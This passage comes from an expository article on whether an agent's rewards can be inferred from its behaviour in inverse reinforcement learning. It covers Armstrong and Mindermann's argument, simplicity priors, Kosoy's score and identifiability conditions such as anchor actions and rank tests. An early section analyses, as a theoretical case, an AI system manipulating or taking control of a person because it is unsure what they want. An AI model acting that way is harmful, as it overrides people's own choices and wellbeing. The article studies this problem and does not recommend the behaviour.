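The choice of planner-reward pair also determines whether changing someone's behavior counts as persuading them or overriding their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI system that can either leave a person alone or change how the person acts, by means ranging from manipulative advertising to drugs or brain surgery. An observer who knows the person's complete policy already knows what they would do after each intervention.

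Suppose a person normally goes to B and stays there, but after seeing an advertisement goes to A and stays there. One pair of planner and reward that fits this behavior describes a rational person who wanted B before the advertisement and wants A after it. In another, the person wants B throughout, but the advertisement has disabled their ability to pursue it. In a third, the person's reward has changed and their planning is disabled, but the disabled planning happens to lead them to what they now want.

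Armstrong and Mindermann define an override as an action that puts a person in a situation where their own policy has high regret. If the person wants B throughout and is at B when the advertisement appears, their regret is 10. If their reward has changed, their regret is 0. The person's behavior fits both planner-reward pairs, so it doesn't determine which regret is correct.

An agent presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then presses a different button. The outsider may have coerced the agent or changed its tastes. Armstrong's post adds that the outsider may also have freed the agent from social obligations that had kept it from pressing the second button. A commenter suggested checking whether the switch harms the agent's evolutionary fitness. That would show which explanation is right only if people wanted what evolution favors, which Armstrong and Mindermann consider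 certainly false.

The ambiguity can give an AI system a reason to interfere. Suppose the system is 99% sure that a person's reward would stay the same after an intervention, and thinks there is a 1% chance it would change. Left alone, the person achieves a value of 5 either way. The system can make the person pursue something much easier, worth 10 if their reward has changed and 4.98 if it has not. The expected value of interfering is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 4.98 ≈ 5.03, so the system interferes, even though it is 99% sure that this makes the person slightly worse off.

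Even a system that knew a person's true reward would gain by taking control of them if they pursued it imperfectly. By the regret definition, leaving such a person to make their own mistakes can count as an override. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism does not yet capture ideas such as mental integrity and self-determination.

The problem remains even when a model explicitly represents changes in preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes pairs of situations that have the same states, possible preferences and transitions, but prompt opposite intuitions about whether an influence is acceptable. The formal structure alone therefore cannot determine which influences are legitimate. The paper also gives the possible reply that the model should have included whatever makes people judge the two situations differently.

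## Whether preferring simpler explanations picks out the right pair

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the common principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts, can't single out the planner and reward that people would consider reasonable. In their view, it only seems simpler to suppose that someone goes to B because they like it there than to suppose that they hate B and always do the opposite of what they want. They prove part of their argument and conjecture the rest, and the dispute is mainly about the conjecture.

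### Measuring simplicity

The standard formal measure of an object's simplicity is its Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A million random coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints them is much shorter than a list of the flips.

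A simplicity prior turns these lengths into probabilities by giving each explanation x a weight of 2^(−K(x)) before any evidence is considered, so every additional bit halves the weight. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) uses such weights to average an agent's performance over many environments, and points out that K is not computable, so researchers can only approximate it.

All compatible pairs predict the observed policy with certainty, so the evidence never changes their relative odds. The choice among them therefore depends entirely on the prior, whereas in most of science the prior matters less as data accumulate.

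K also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the reasonable pair and all other pairs need very long programs. Switching languages changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them, but this constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages. Defining "reasonable" here is a long-standing open problem.

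### Wrong pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair

The formal part of the argument starts from any compatible pair. Applying its planner to its reward gives the policy, and a few more operations turn the policy into one of the three degenerate pairs (indifferent, greedy and negated greedy). These operations are short in ordinary languages. The greedy planner, for example, needs only a loop that goes through the actions and remembers the best one so far. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if converting a pair into a degenerate one, or negating it, never adds more than c bits:

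K(converted pair) ≤ K(original pair) + c

Their Proposition 7 follows from applying the conversions to the simplest compatible pair. This produces the three degenerate pairs, so each is at most c bits longer than the simplest pair. By Proposition 8, a pair (p, R) and its negation (−p, −R) differ in length by at most c bits. The limit applies in both directions because negating a pair twice restores it.

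### What a gap of c bits means

Armstrong and Mindermann say that two pairs have "comparable complexity" if they differ by at most c bits. Such a difference can still be decisive, because the prior odds between two pairs are 2 to the power of the difference. A difference of one bit gives odds of 2 to 1, 10 bits give about 1,000 to 1, and 100 bits give about 10³⁰ to 1.

Suppose the simplest pair for a person's policy takes a billion bits and c is 100. A degenerate pair is then at most 0.00001% longer than the simplest one. But if the reasonable pair is the simplest and each degenerate pair is 100 bits longer, the prior favors the reasonable pair over each of them by about 10³⁰ to 1. Proposition 7 limits how much longer the degenerate pairs can be than the simplest pair, but it doesn't show that they are shorter than the reasonable one.

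The weights of wrong pairs can also add up. A thousand wrong pairs, each 10 bits longer than the right pair, together have about as much weight as the right pair.

The negated pair is harder to dismiss because negation takes so little code. In the two-state world, the programs for the optimal pair and its negation may differ by little more than a minus sign, and which one is shorter depends on the programming language. Control engineers usually frame problems as minimization, so a language designed for them might have a short command for minimizing and none for maximizing, which would make the negated pair simpler. The choice of language is a poor basis for deciding whether someone loves B or hates it.

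### Why the reasonable pair may be more complex

The second part of the argument, Conjecture 9, is that the complexity of a reasonable pair is not close to the minimum. "Reasonable" means compatible with human judgments about rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann don't try to prove the conjecture, because they have no formal definition of a reasonable pair and think finding one would probably solve the whole problem.

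Their main argument is that a reasonable pair contains a lot of information about biases. Anyone who knows the planner and the reward can calculate the person's regret in every state, which shows where the person goes wrong and how badly. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because their agents make either no mistakes or the same one at every step.

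Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that this information is not already in the policy, since people who see the same behavior judge it differently. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviors in systematically different ways. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A reasonable pair would therefore also contain information about whoever judged it reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behavior and have not found one.

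If the conjecture is true, even a small amount of extra information is enough to rule out the reasonable pair. For example, if the judgments about biases add 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text, the prior odds against that pair are about 10³⁰¹ to 1.

### Counting running time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, so the shortest program for a person's policy might simulate a universe until someone in it writes the policy down. A prior that also penalizes slow programs seems better suited to explaining a mind with limited computing power.

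Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures of this kind. If l is the combined length of the programs for the planner and the reward, and t is the time they take to compute the policy, the measures are the smallest possible values of

Kt = l + log t and KT = l + t

The indifferent planner does well on both measures because it ignores the reward and takes no longer than the policy. The greedy planner seems to do worse. To find the action with a reward of 1, it has to check every action, and each check runs the policy again. With 1,000 actions, this takes about 1,000 times as long. The extra time adds only about 10 bits to Kt, but if the policy takes a million steps to compute, it adds about a billion to KT.

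Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this slowdown with a planner that reads the reward's source code. If the code only runs the policy and returns 1 for a matching action, the planner runs the policy once and takes the action it outputs. For any other code, it acts greedily. The greedy pair is then almost as fast as the policy. This changes the definition of a planner, which originally received only the reward function, not its code. The indifferent pair needs no such change, so penalizing slow programs doesn't remove the problem.

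Other restrictions fail too. Limiting only the planner's complexity allows the greedy pair, and limiting only the reward's complexity allows the indifferent one. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but still allows a mixture that is indifferent in some states and greedy in the others.

### Could the reasonable pair be the simplest after all?

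The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the formal part of the argument is consistent with the opposite conclusion, which he calls the Occam sufficiency hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the policy. A program for a degenerate pair also has to generate the policy. If the shortest way to do that is to apply the intended planner to the intended reward, the program contains the intended pair and a little more, so it is slightly longer than the program for the intended pair alone.

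This is plausible for a chess program. A table of its moves in every position would be astronomically long, but the program itself may consist of a fairly short search procedure and a definition of winning. Even someone who claims that the program has no goal and simply makes these moves would probably have to include the search procedure and the definition of winning to describe the moves briefly.

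Kokotajlo also rejects the arguments for Conjecture 9. Human behavior comes from a huge, messy brain, so every way of generating it is complex. The complexity of the intended pair therefore doesn't show that a simpler pair exists. The intended pair contains information that the policy lacks, but so does every program that generates the policy, including the shortest. People have long searched for a simple account of human preferences without finding one, but physicists haven't found a complete theory either, and few people conclude from this that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

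Armstrong answered that the intended pair determines two things, the policy and a complicated set of facts about biases. A program for the pair can therefore be at most slightly shorter than the shortest program for both:

K(p, R) ≥ K(policy, biases) − a small constant

Armstrong compared this to two compressed files. One unpacks into a picture, and the other into the same picture and a second, complex one. If the second picture is at least partly independent of the first, the second file has to be larger. Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what Armstrong needs to prove, because under his hypothesis the facts about biases add almost no complexity. Armstrong accepted that there might be a simple way to derive the biases from the policy, but took nobody having found one as evidence against it.

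That evidence is weak. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, there is a recipe that is simple to state: find the shortest program that generates the policy, and read off the planner and the reward. But nobody could follow it, because no general method can find shortest programs. The failure of philosophers and economists counts only against a recipe that people can use.

A more serious difficulty for the hypothesis is that the shortest program for human behavior may not have separate parts for the planner and the reward that could be "read off". Kokotajlo suspects that it would have many components, and that people would have to debate which ones an AI system should be faithful to and which ones it should improve on. He doesn't believe his own hypothesis, but he claims that Armstrong and Mindermann haven't refuted it, and he is right. Their conjecture is still more plausible for people than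 for a chess program built from a search procedure and a goal.

Simplicity can help once the observer has made some assumptions about the planner. Suppose someone gives little to charity, gives conspicuously, and chooses ineffective charities. They may care about the poor and make several unrelated mistakes, or they may want to look as if they care. Kokotajlo suggests that people who prefer the second explanation are using something like Occam's razor. But both explanations assume the person is trying to get what they want, so the comparison already excludes the degenerate and negated pairs.

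### The comparison with physics

Kokotajlo also objects that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe by applying laws to initial conditions, much as applying a planner to a reward gives a policy. This split also has degenerate versions, such as empty initial conditions with a single law that this exact history happens, or initial conditions that contain the whole history with laws that do nothing. Both are nearly as simple as the simplest combination of laws and initial conditions, so if such pairs stop Occam's razor from identifying preferences, they should also stop it from identifying physical laws.

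Armstrong replied that physicists want to predict events, and they don't need the right split for that. His post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares general relativity with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favor either theory, and an engineer could use either one with the same results. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, but an AI system may do very different things depending on which one it acts on. One reader gave the example of someone who drinks coffee and has never tried heroin. One account treats drinking coffee as a mistake that the person would be glad to avoid, while another treats not trying heroin as the mistake.

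Kokotajlo replied that science also has to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether anyone would have launched nuclear missiles if the launch codes had appeared on the internet. If the only law is that this exact history happens, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, so publishing the codes would have been harmless. He is right that a bad split between laws and initial conditions gives bad answers to such questions, so physics sometimes has to do more than predict what actually happens.

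However, physicists have far more evidence about the split. The laws take the state of the world at one moment and produce the next, so a single history contains very many inputs and outputs of the same laws, and experiments can add more. Another participant in the exchange pointed out that an observer of a person sees only one policy, which is the planner's output for a single reward, and never sees the reward itself. The analogy therefore shows that simple degenerate rivals don't by themselves make a problem hopeless, but it doesn't show that preferences are as easy to find as physical laws.

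*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) finds no serious basis, even in science, for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and questions whether choosing by simplicity leads to good decisions. It also quotes a defense of Occam's razor from statistical learning theory that doesn't assume the truth is simple. But that theory is about how well a rule chosen from limited data predicts new cases. An observer who already knows the complete policy has no new cases to predict, so the defense doesn't apply.

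### What people say about themselves

Another suggestion in the exchange was to require explanations to fit everything we observe about people, including what they say. People say things like "If I were more rational, I would be exercising instead of watching TV." They would also deny that they want nothing. Such statements seem to rule out the degenerate pairs.

Speaking is an action, so a person's complete policy already includes everything they would say. The indifferent planner produces these sentences too, and the greedy agent gets a reward of 1 for each one. Armstrong argued that an observer needs further assumptions to decide whether a statement is true. Armstrong and Mindermann also mention evidence that people's reports about their own values change with question order, and that people have blind spots about their own biases.

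Even so, we can learn a lot about people's rewards from their statements if we assume that they usually tell the truth about what they want. Under that assumption, someone who says they like being at B probably doesn't have a reward of −1 for staying there. This is much weaker than assuming that people always choose well, but it is still a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because the policy alone can't confirm it.

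Armstrong thinks normative assumptions also explain why the reasonable pair seems simple to us. People understand each other through a shared theory of mind. This theory makes it easy to split behavior into wants and mistakes, but it is very hard to write down as a program. A programming language with the theory built in would give the reasonable pair a short program, but the normative assumptions would then be part of the language.

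### Scoring goals by how capably an agent pursues them

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau et al., 2018) uses simplicity differently. It assumes that the agent takes an optimal action with probability 1 − ε, and then infers the agent's utility function, which assigns each course of events a number for how good it is. Fixing the planner this way excludes the negated pair.

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, argues, against Armstrong and Mindermann, that it may be possible to infer a capable agent's goal from its policy. Her measure compares the complexity of a goal with the complexity of a policy that achieves it. When the agent's beliefs about its environment are known, a utility function U gets the score

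K(simplest policy that does at least as well by U as the agent does) − K(U)

A goal scores highly if it is easy to describe but hard to achieve as well as the agent does. The table gives made-up numbers for a strong chess program.

| Possible goal | Bits to describe the goal | Bits for the simplest policy that does as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at chess | 2,000 | 50,000 | 48,000 |
| Make exactly the moves this program makes | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
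| Lose at chess | 2,000 | 100 | −1,900 |
| Nothing (all outcomes are equally good) | 10 | 100 | 90 |

The second row is the greedy pair, which gains nothing because its goal is about as complex as the policy. The goal of losing at chess scores badly because even a trivial program is at least as good at losing as a program that usually wins. An ordinary simplicity prior may separate the right pair from these alternatives by only a few bits, whereas this score separates them by tens of thousands. Changing the programming language while keeping the assumed beliefs fixed changes the score by at most a constant, which matters less when the gaps are this large.

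The large gap requires that no short program play equally well. But a short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible continuation to the end of the game. If that program took 3,000 bits, the score for winning would fall from 48,000 to 1,000. A reader of Kosoy's article raised this problem for explicit optimization algorithms in general, which tend to be short. Kosoy agreed that it was important and said that a realistic version would also have to count computing time. That would heavily penalize exhaustive search, which would take far too long.

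The score may also fail to identify a unique goal. Kosoy conjectured that if an ideal agent with unlimited computing power is optimal for two utility functions, then around any course of events the two differ only by positive scaling and an added constant. She later accepted a counterexample in which the agent's utility function is changed to zero for everything that follows some action the agent never takes. The agent is also optimal for the changed function, but the two functions can differ by more than scaling and a constant. Kosoy thinks a modified conjecture might be true.

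Even if it is, Kosoy expects nearly perfect inference only for agents that are already nearly optimal, and those agents need little help. For a less capable agent, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it better. She therefore suggests giving the helper some advantage over the agent, such as more computing power.

Researchers have also proposed ways to measure how goal-directed an agent is, but these don't necessarily show whether it is pursuing a goal or its opposite. The measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) gives an agent the same score for minimizing a utility function as for maximizing it. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) consider the most rigorous definitions too hard to compute in realistic settings. They instead propose measuring how much more likely a policy is to come from optimizing a randomly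 chosen reward than from choosing actions at random.

Kosoy's score avoids the degenerate and negated pairs, but it doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The score assumes that an agent's goal is something the agent is good at achieving, and the policy alone isn't enough to verify this. The assumption is plausible for a chess program, but less safe for a smoker who has tried for years to quit and is very good at getting cigarettes. The score could easily favor smoking as the goal, even if the person sincerely wants to stop.

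## Assumptions about the reward and the environment that make the reward unique

Kosoy's score depends on an assumption about how well an agent pursues its goal. Most research on identifiability goes further and assumes the whole planner is known. The planner is usually softmax with correct beliefs, and the observer knows its discount factor and temperature. Under these assumptions, a complete policy determines the reward up to potential shaping, which leaves one free number for each state.

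A further assumption that rules out all shaping except adding the same constant to every reward makes the reward unique up to that constant. The constant often remains unknown because it changes the value of every state by the same amount and so doesn't affect the agent's choices. Fixing the temperature sets the scale of the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that choices determine only the ratio of the reward to the temperature. An agent with twice the reward and twice the temperature would behave the same way in every environment.

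### Two discount factors or two environments

Suppose an observer sees two softmax agents that have the same reward but different discount factors or different dynamics. For each agent, the formula in Cao and colleagues' Theorem 1 expresses the reward in terms of the policy and an unknown value function. Setting the two expressions equal eliminates the reward:

v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) − v₂(s) + γ₂ Σ T₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′) = λ log π₂(a | s) − λ log π₁(a | s)

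There is one such equation for each state and action, and the unknowns are the 2|S| values of v₁ and v₂. Cao and colleagues call the two settings "value-distinguishing" if the equations determine these values except for the effect of adding a constant to the reward. Adding a constant is then the only change to the reward that counts as potential shaping in both settings. They proved that, in this case, at most one reward fits both policies, up to a constant.

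*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano et al., 2022) restates this condition in a form that a computer can easily check. The coefficients of the equations form a matrix with |S| × |A| rows and 2|S| columns. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank of this matrix, its number of linearly independent rows, is 2|S| − 1. The test uses only the dynamics and the discount factors, so an observer can run it before collecting any behavior.

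If the agents differ only in their discount factors, the test is simpler. Subtracting each other action's transition matrix from that of a reference action and stacking the results must give a matrix of rank |S| − 1. In the two-state world, the stay-minus-move matrix has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each row is the negative of the other, so the rank is 1, as required.

For example, suppose a second agent in the two-state world has the same reward but a discount factor of 0, so it ignores the future. With λ = 1, it takes each action at A with probability 0.5 and stays at B with probability 0.73. From its log-odds, we can infer that both actions at A have the same reward and that staying at B is worth 1 more than leaving, but not how the rewards at B compare with those at A.

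The patient agent, with γ = 0.9, supplies this information. It moves from A with probability 0.665, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.686. Both actions at A have the same reward, so this preference must come from the future:

0.9 × (V(B) − V(A)) = 0.686

B is therefore worth 0.762 more than A. For staying, the formula in Theorem 1 reduces to R(s, stay) = log π(stay | s) + 0.1 V(s), so

R(B, stay) − R(A, stay) = (−0.170 + 1.094) + 0.1 × 0.762 = 1.00

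Staying at B must earn 1 more than every other action, which is the true reward up to a constant.

We can also use the two policies to test the assumption that the agents share a reward. The patient agent's log-odds of heading for B are higher than the impatient agent's by 0.686 at A (0.686 instead of 0) and by 0.686 at B (1.686 instead of 1). If these differences were unequal, no shared reward could explain both policies. In general, when the rank test succeeds, the policies must satisfy |S|(|A| − 2) + 1 conditions like this one for a shared reward to explain them, which is 201 conditions for a world with 100 states and 4 actions.

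Satisfying these conditions doesn't prove that the agents have the same reward. Suppose the impatient agent received an extra reward of 5 for every step at A, whatever action it took. It would make the same choices, so the observer would wrongly attribute the patient agent's reward to both.

### Passing the rank test with imperfect data

In simulations, the condition is often easy to satisfy. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random worlds with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time. They also simulated experts on a 10-by-10 grid where each move had a probability α of leading to a random neighboring square. Two experts, one with α = 0.2 and the other with α = 0.4, were enough to recover the reward up to a constant. So were two experts on the same grid with different discount factors.

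But two settings can pass the test and still be too similar to be useful. If the discount factors in the two-state world were 0.9 and 0.89, the rank would still be 3, but the two policies would be almost identical. Cao and colleagues suggest looking at the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. The smallest is always zero because of the unknown constant. The ratio of the largest to the second-smallest is an upper bound on how much the calculation can magnify errors in the estimated policies. This ratio is about 3 for discount factors of 0.9 and 0, but about 360 for 0.9 and 0.89.

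A tiny error in the estimated dynamics can raise the rank of a matrix and make an unidentifiable reward look identifiable. Rolland and colleagues give a safer criterion. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, the true matrix passes the rank test whenever the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor. In the two-state world, this would require ε to be below about 0.45 for discount factors of 0.9 and 0, and below about 0.004 for 0.9 and 0.89.

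Outside simulations, the harder problem is finding suitable agents. Two people who differ only in patience are rare, and the observer must also know how patient each one is. Rawat and Rust mention a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that experts with different planning horizons can reveal both the reward and the discount factors. Rolland and colleagues suggest following one expert whose environment changes, which works if the expert adapts to each change and keeps the same reward.

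An observer who can design the environments can learn the reward even from an optimal agent. Amin and Singh's procedure does this by offering the agent gambles, though it leaves both the constant and the scale of the reward unknown. It suits laboratory experiments, where the experimenter controls the odds, better than records of everyday behavior.

### Things the agent cannot influence

Rolland and colleagues proved that if the state includes an exogenous variable, the reward can't be identified, even up to a constant, from any number of experts or environments. They call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its previous value, not on the agent's actions or the rest of the state.

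Suppose the two-state world also has weather. An extra reward of 5 on sunny days adds the same expected amount to every policy, so agents with and without it act identically, even when observed in many climates. This ambiguity matters for judging how well off the agent is on a rainy day, but not for deciding what it should do.

Many economic models contain exogenous variables. Rolland and colleagues tested a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity changes at random. With 20 levels of capital and 20 of productivity, the model has 400 states. Two versions with different amounts of randomness in productivity gave a rank of 552, below the 799 needed.

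In another test, Rolland and colleagues added wind to a grid, for a total of 400 states. Observing more experts, each in different wind conditions, reduced the ambiguity up to the fourth expert but not beyond. They conjecture that this limit is related to the number of possible wind directions. The reward was still not unique, but the one recovered was good enough to find the best policy under new wind conditions.

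### Anchor actions

Economists usually make the reward unique by assuming that they know the reward of one action in each state. This anchor action, b, can differ between states, and its known reward is g(s). Kang derives the other rewards by building on work by Hotz and Miller (1993) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

For a softmax agent, λ log π(b | s) = Q(s, b) − V(s). By the Bellman equation, Q(s, b) is g(s) plus the discounted value of the next state. Combining the two gives an equation in which only V is unknown:

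V(s) = g(s) − λ log π(b | s) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, b) V(s′)

The equation for V has the same form as the equation for the value of always choosing b while earning g(s) − λ log π(b | s) at each step, so it has exactly one solution. Once V is known, the formula in Theorem 1 gives the reward of every other action.

In the two-state world, the true reward for "move" is 0 in both states, so "move" is a correct anchor. Solving the equations V(A) = 0.408 + 0.9 V(B) and V(B) = 1.856 + 0.9 V(A) gives the agent's true soft values, V(A) = 10.94 and V(B) = 11.70. The reward for staying at B is then log 0.844 + 0.1 × 11.70 = 1, and the reward for staying at A is 0.

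Suppose the observer instead assumes that "stay" has reward 0 everywhere, which is false at B. The equations become V(A) = 1.094 + 0.9 V(A) and V(B) = 0.170 + 0.9 V(B). V(A) is still 10.94, but V(B) is only 1.70, so A now seems much more valuable than B.

| State and action | True reward | Inferred if "move" pays 0 | Inferred if "stay" pays 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, move | 0 | 0 | 9 |
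| B, stay | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, move | 0 | 0 | −10 |

The last column shows the shaped reward from the earlier example of exact returns, with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10, so the softmax policy is exactly the same.

An error of 1 in a single assumed reward produces errors of 9 and 10 because it recurs at every step the agent stays at B, which multiplies it by 10. If all the assumed rewards were too high by the same amount, the resulting errors would be much smaller, since every inferred reward would be too high by only that amount.

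An agent's behavior can't reveal that an anchor is false. Fixing |S| rewards leaves |S| × (|A| − 1) unknown, which is also how many independent numbers the policy contains, so every choice of anchor fits every softmax policy perfectly. Kang calls the anchor "a normalization, not a restriction" for this reason. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards and can give wrong predictions when the environment changes. Both descriptions are accurate, but "normalization" suggests a choice of units, and the table shows that the choice of anchor can change which state the agent seems to value.

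The justification for an anchor therefore has to come from something other than the behavior. In Rust's study of bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, and its reward depends on the price of a new engine, which an observer could look up. Rawat and Rust also describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in installments. Its anchor is to stop reading, with a reward of 0. That reward is plausible, but it assumes that what readers do instead is equally good whichever installment they stop at.

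### Estimating rewards with an anchor

The derivation uses the expected value of the next state, which is hard to calculate in large environments with unknown dynamics. GLADIUS, a method that Kang, Yoganarasimhan and colleagues published in 2025, avoids estimating the dynamics. As Rawat and Rust explain, it trains one neural network to represent the Q-function and another to represent the expected value of the next state. Subtracting the second network's discounted output from the first network's output gives the reward.

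The second network is necessary because a log of behavior usually contains only one next state for each step. Kang shows that if a method minimizes the squared difference between each Q-value and the value calculated from that one outcome, the error includes the random variation between outcomes. More data doesn't remove this bias. GLADIUS estimates the variation and subtracts it. If the networks can represent the true functions, GLADIUS's error shrinks towards zero with more training and more data, but the method still needs an anchor action to identify the reward.

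*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that the observer doesn't need to know the reward of any single action. A known average is enough:

Σ μ(a | s) R(s, a) = g(s) for every state s

where μ gives the weight of each action. An anchor is the special case in which one action has all the weight. Assuming that the two rewards in each state of the two-state world average 0 gives the standardized rewards used earlier to measure the distance between reward functions. They misstate the agent's reward in the same way as a false anchor does.

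Averages can come from separate data. Historical medical records, for example, might show how patients in each condition fared under standard care, even if they don't show which treatment each patient received. If those patients' doctors followed the same policy as the doctors under study, the average outcome in each condition gives g.

In a simulation with 20 actions, adding 5,000 such outcome records to the behavioral data reduced the mean squared error of the inferred reward from 0.443 to 0.210. The higher error came from the same method with a correct anchor but no outcome data. Measuring outcomes improved the estimate because they provide evidence about the reward that no amount of behavior can.

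The method is also more accurate when the agent rarely chooses the anchor action. DeepPQR, an earlier method, estimates the anchor's Q-values only from steps on which the agent chose it. When the number of actions rose from 5 to 40, the number of these steps fell from about 6,400 to 800, and DeepPQR's error rose above 4. The new method's error stayed below 0.5 because it learned from all the steps.

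### Rewards that depend only on the state

Another common assumption is that the agent cares where it is but not what it does. The two actions in a state then have the same reward, so any preference between them must come from the values of the next states:

λ log (π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)) = γ (expected V after a − expected V after a′)

Cao and colleagues proved that a state-only reward fits the policy exactly when some V satisfies all these equations. The reward is then unique up to a constant if only constant functions have the same expected value at the next state under every action. This is the same rank condition that applies to two agents with different discount factors, but here one agent is enough.

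The data can contradict a false assumption of this kind, but not a false anchor. In the two-state world, if the reward depended only on the state, the log-odds of heading for B would equal 0.9 × (V(B) − V(A)) in both states. They are 0.686 at A and 1.686 at B, so no state-only reward explains the policy. The observer can correctly conclude that the agent also cares about its actions.

If the dynamics are too limited, the reward isn't unique even when the assumption is true. Suppose a world has three states, A, B and C, and in each state one action leads to A while the other leads to B or C with equal probability. The agent's choices then depend only on the value of A and the average value of B and C, so raising the reward of B by 1 and lowering the reward of C by 1 doesn't change its behavior.

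Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) rely on a state-only reward in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they look for rewards that carry over to new dynamics, such as those of a simulated ant with disabled legs. Their method trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from those of a learning agent, while the agent learns to make its steps indistinguishable. The classifier's score contains the expression

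g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

in which g is meant to become the reward and h to absorb any potential shaping. Kang lists what this requires. The reward must depend only on the state, the dynamics must be deterministic, and training must reach an exact equilibrium. The states must also be connected in a particular way. Two states count as linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, and chains of such links must connect all the states.

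Each requirement matters. If g may depend on the action, then for every h there is a g that fits equally well. If chance affects the next state, the score varies with the outcome, while the agent's preference depends on the average over outcomes. Cao and colleagues also found that Fu and colleagues had not stated precisely what the actions must be able to do, and showed that the result extends to worlds with chance if each state has as many independent actions as it has possible next states.

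The condition on links fails for a person who spends every day at one of several offices and every evening at one of several restaurants, because no restaurant is linked to an office. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to the reward of every office and subtracting 10 from the reward of every restaurant does not change the person's choices, since 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. An observer can find out which office and which restaurant the person prefers, but not whether they prefer being at an office to being at a restaurant.

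The assumption that rewards don't depend on actions is often false. Rawat and Rust point out that in economics they usually do. A shopper who buys a coat pays for it, and the observer wants to know how the shopper weighs the price against having the coat.

### Rewards that stay the same until a deadline

An agent with a deadline has less future to consider as the deadline approaches. If its reward doesn't change over time, observing one such agent can therefore give the same kind of evidence as observing two agents with different discount factors.

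Suppose the agent in the two-state world starts at A and makes only two decisions. At the last decision, it behaves like the agent that ignores the future, so it would move from A with probability 0.50 and stay at B with probability 0.73. At the first decision, it moves from A with probability 0.64. The increase from 0.50 to 0.64 shows how much more one final step at B is worth than one at A, and this determines the reward up to a constant.

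*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2021) studies deterministic worlds of this kind. According to Rawat and Rust, it proves that the graph of possible moves must be coverable and aperiodic for the reward to be identifiable. Roughly, the agent must be able to reach all states in the same number of steps, and the world must not force it through a fixed cycle. The example of the offices and restaurants also fails this condition, because the time of day determines which kind of place the person is in.

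Cao and colleagues extended the result to worlds with random transitions and to agents that receive a known reward at the end. They showed that a deadline of d + 1 steps is long enough in a deterministic world where the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps. The two-state world has d = 1, so two decisions suffice.

The observer has to know the final reward to distinguish it from the rewards the agent receives earlier. Someone who saves money until the last day of their life may enjoy saving or may want to leave money to their children. An observer who wrongly assumes that nothing after that day matters to the person will mistake the value of the inheritance for a reward for saving.

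### Known features

The observer can also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the time and cost of a journey, so that only the weights are unknown. Rolland and colleagues extended their rank test to this case and applied it to the investing firm, whose reward was not identifiable without such a restriction. The firm's reward was its output plus its remaining capital minus its investment. With these three terms as features, the rank rose to 803, the maximum possible.

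The policies of two simulated firms therefore determined all three weights exactly. Even the constant that usually remains unknown was determined, because no combination of the features gives the same nonzero reward for every state and action. The assumption also rules out an arbitrary reward for each level of productivity, the kind of ambiguity that exogenous variables create.

The assumption that the reward depends only on a short list of features is easy to contradict. In this example, three weights have to fit two policies that together contain 15,200 independent probabilities. If the firm cared about something else, such as its reputation, the fit would probably be poor.

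But a perfect fit doesn't show that the features are right. In the two-state world, an observer might use a single feature that is 1 for staying at B and 0 otherwise. Another might use a feature that is 9 for moving from A, −10 for leaving B and 0 otherwise. Both observers would find a weight of 1 and predict the agent's behavior perfectly.

### Rewards that change rarely or have few components

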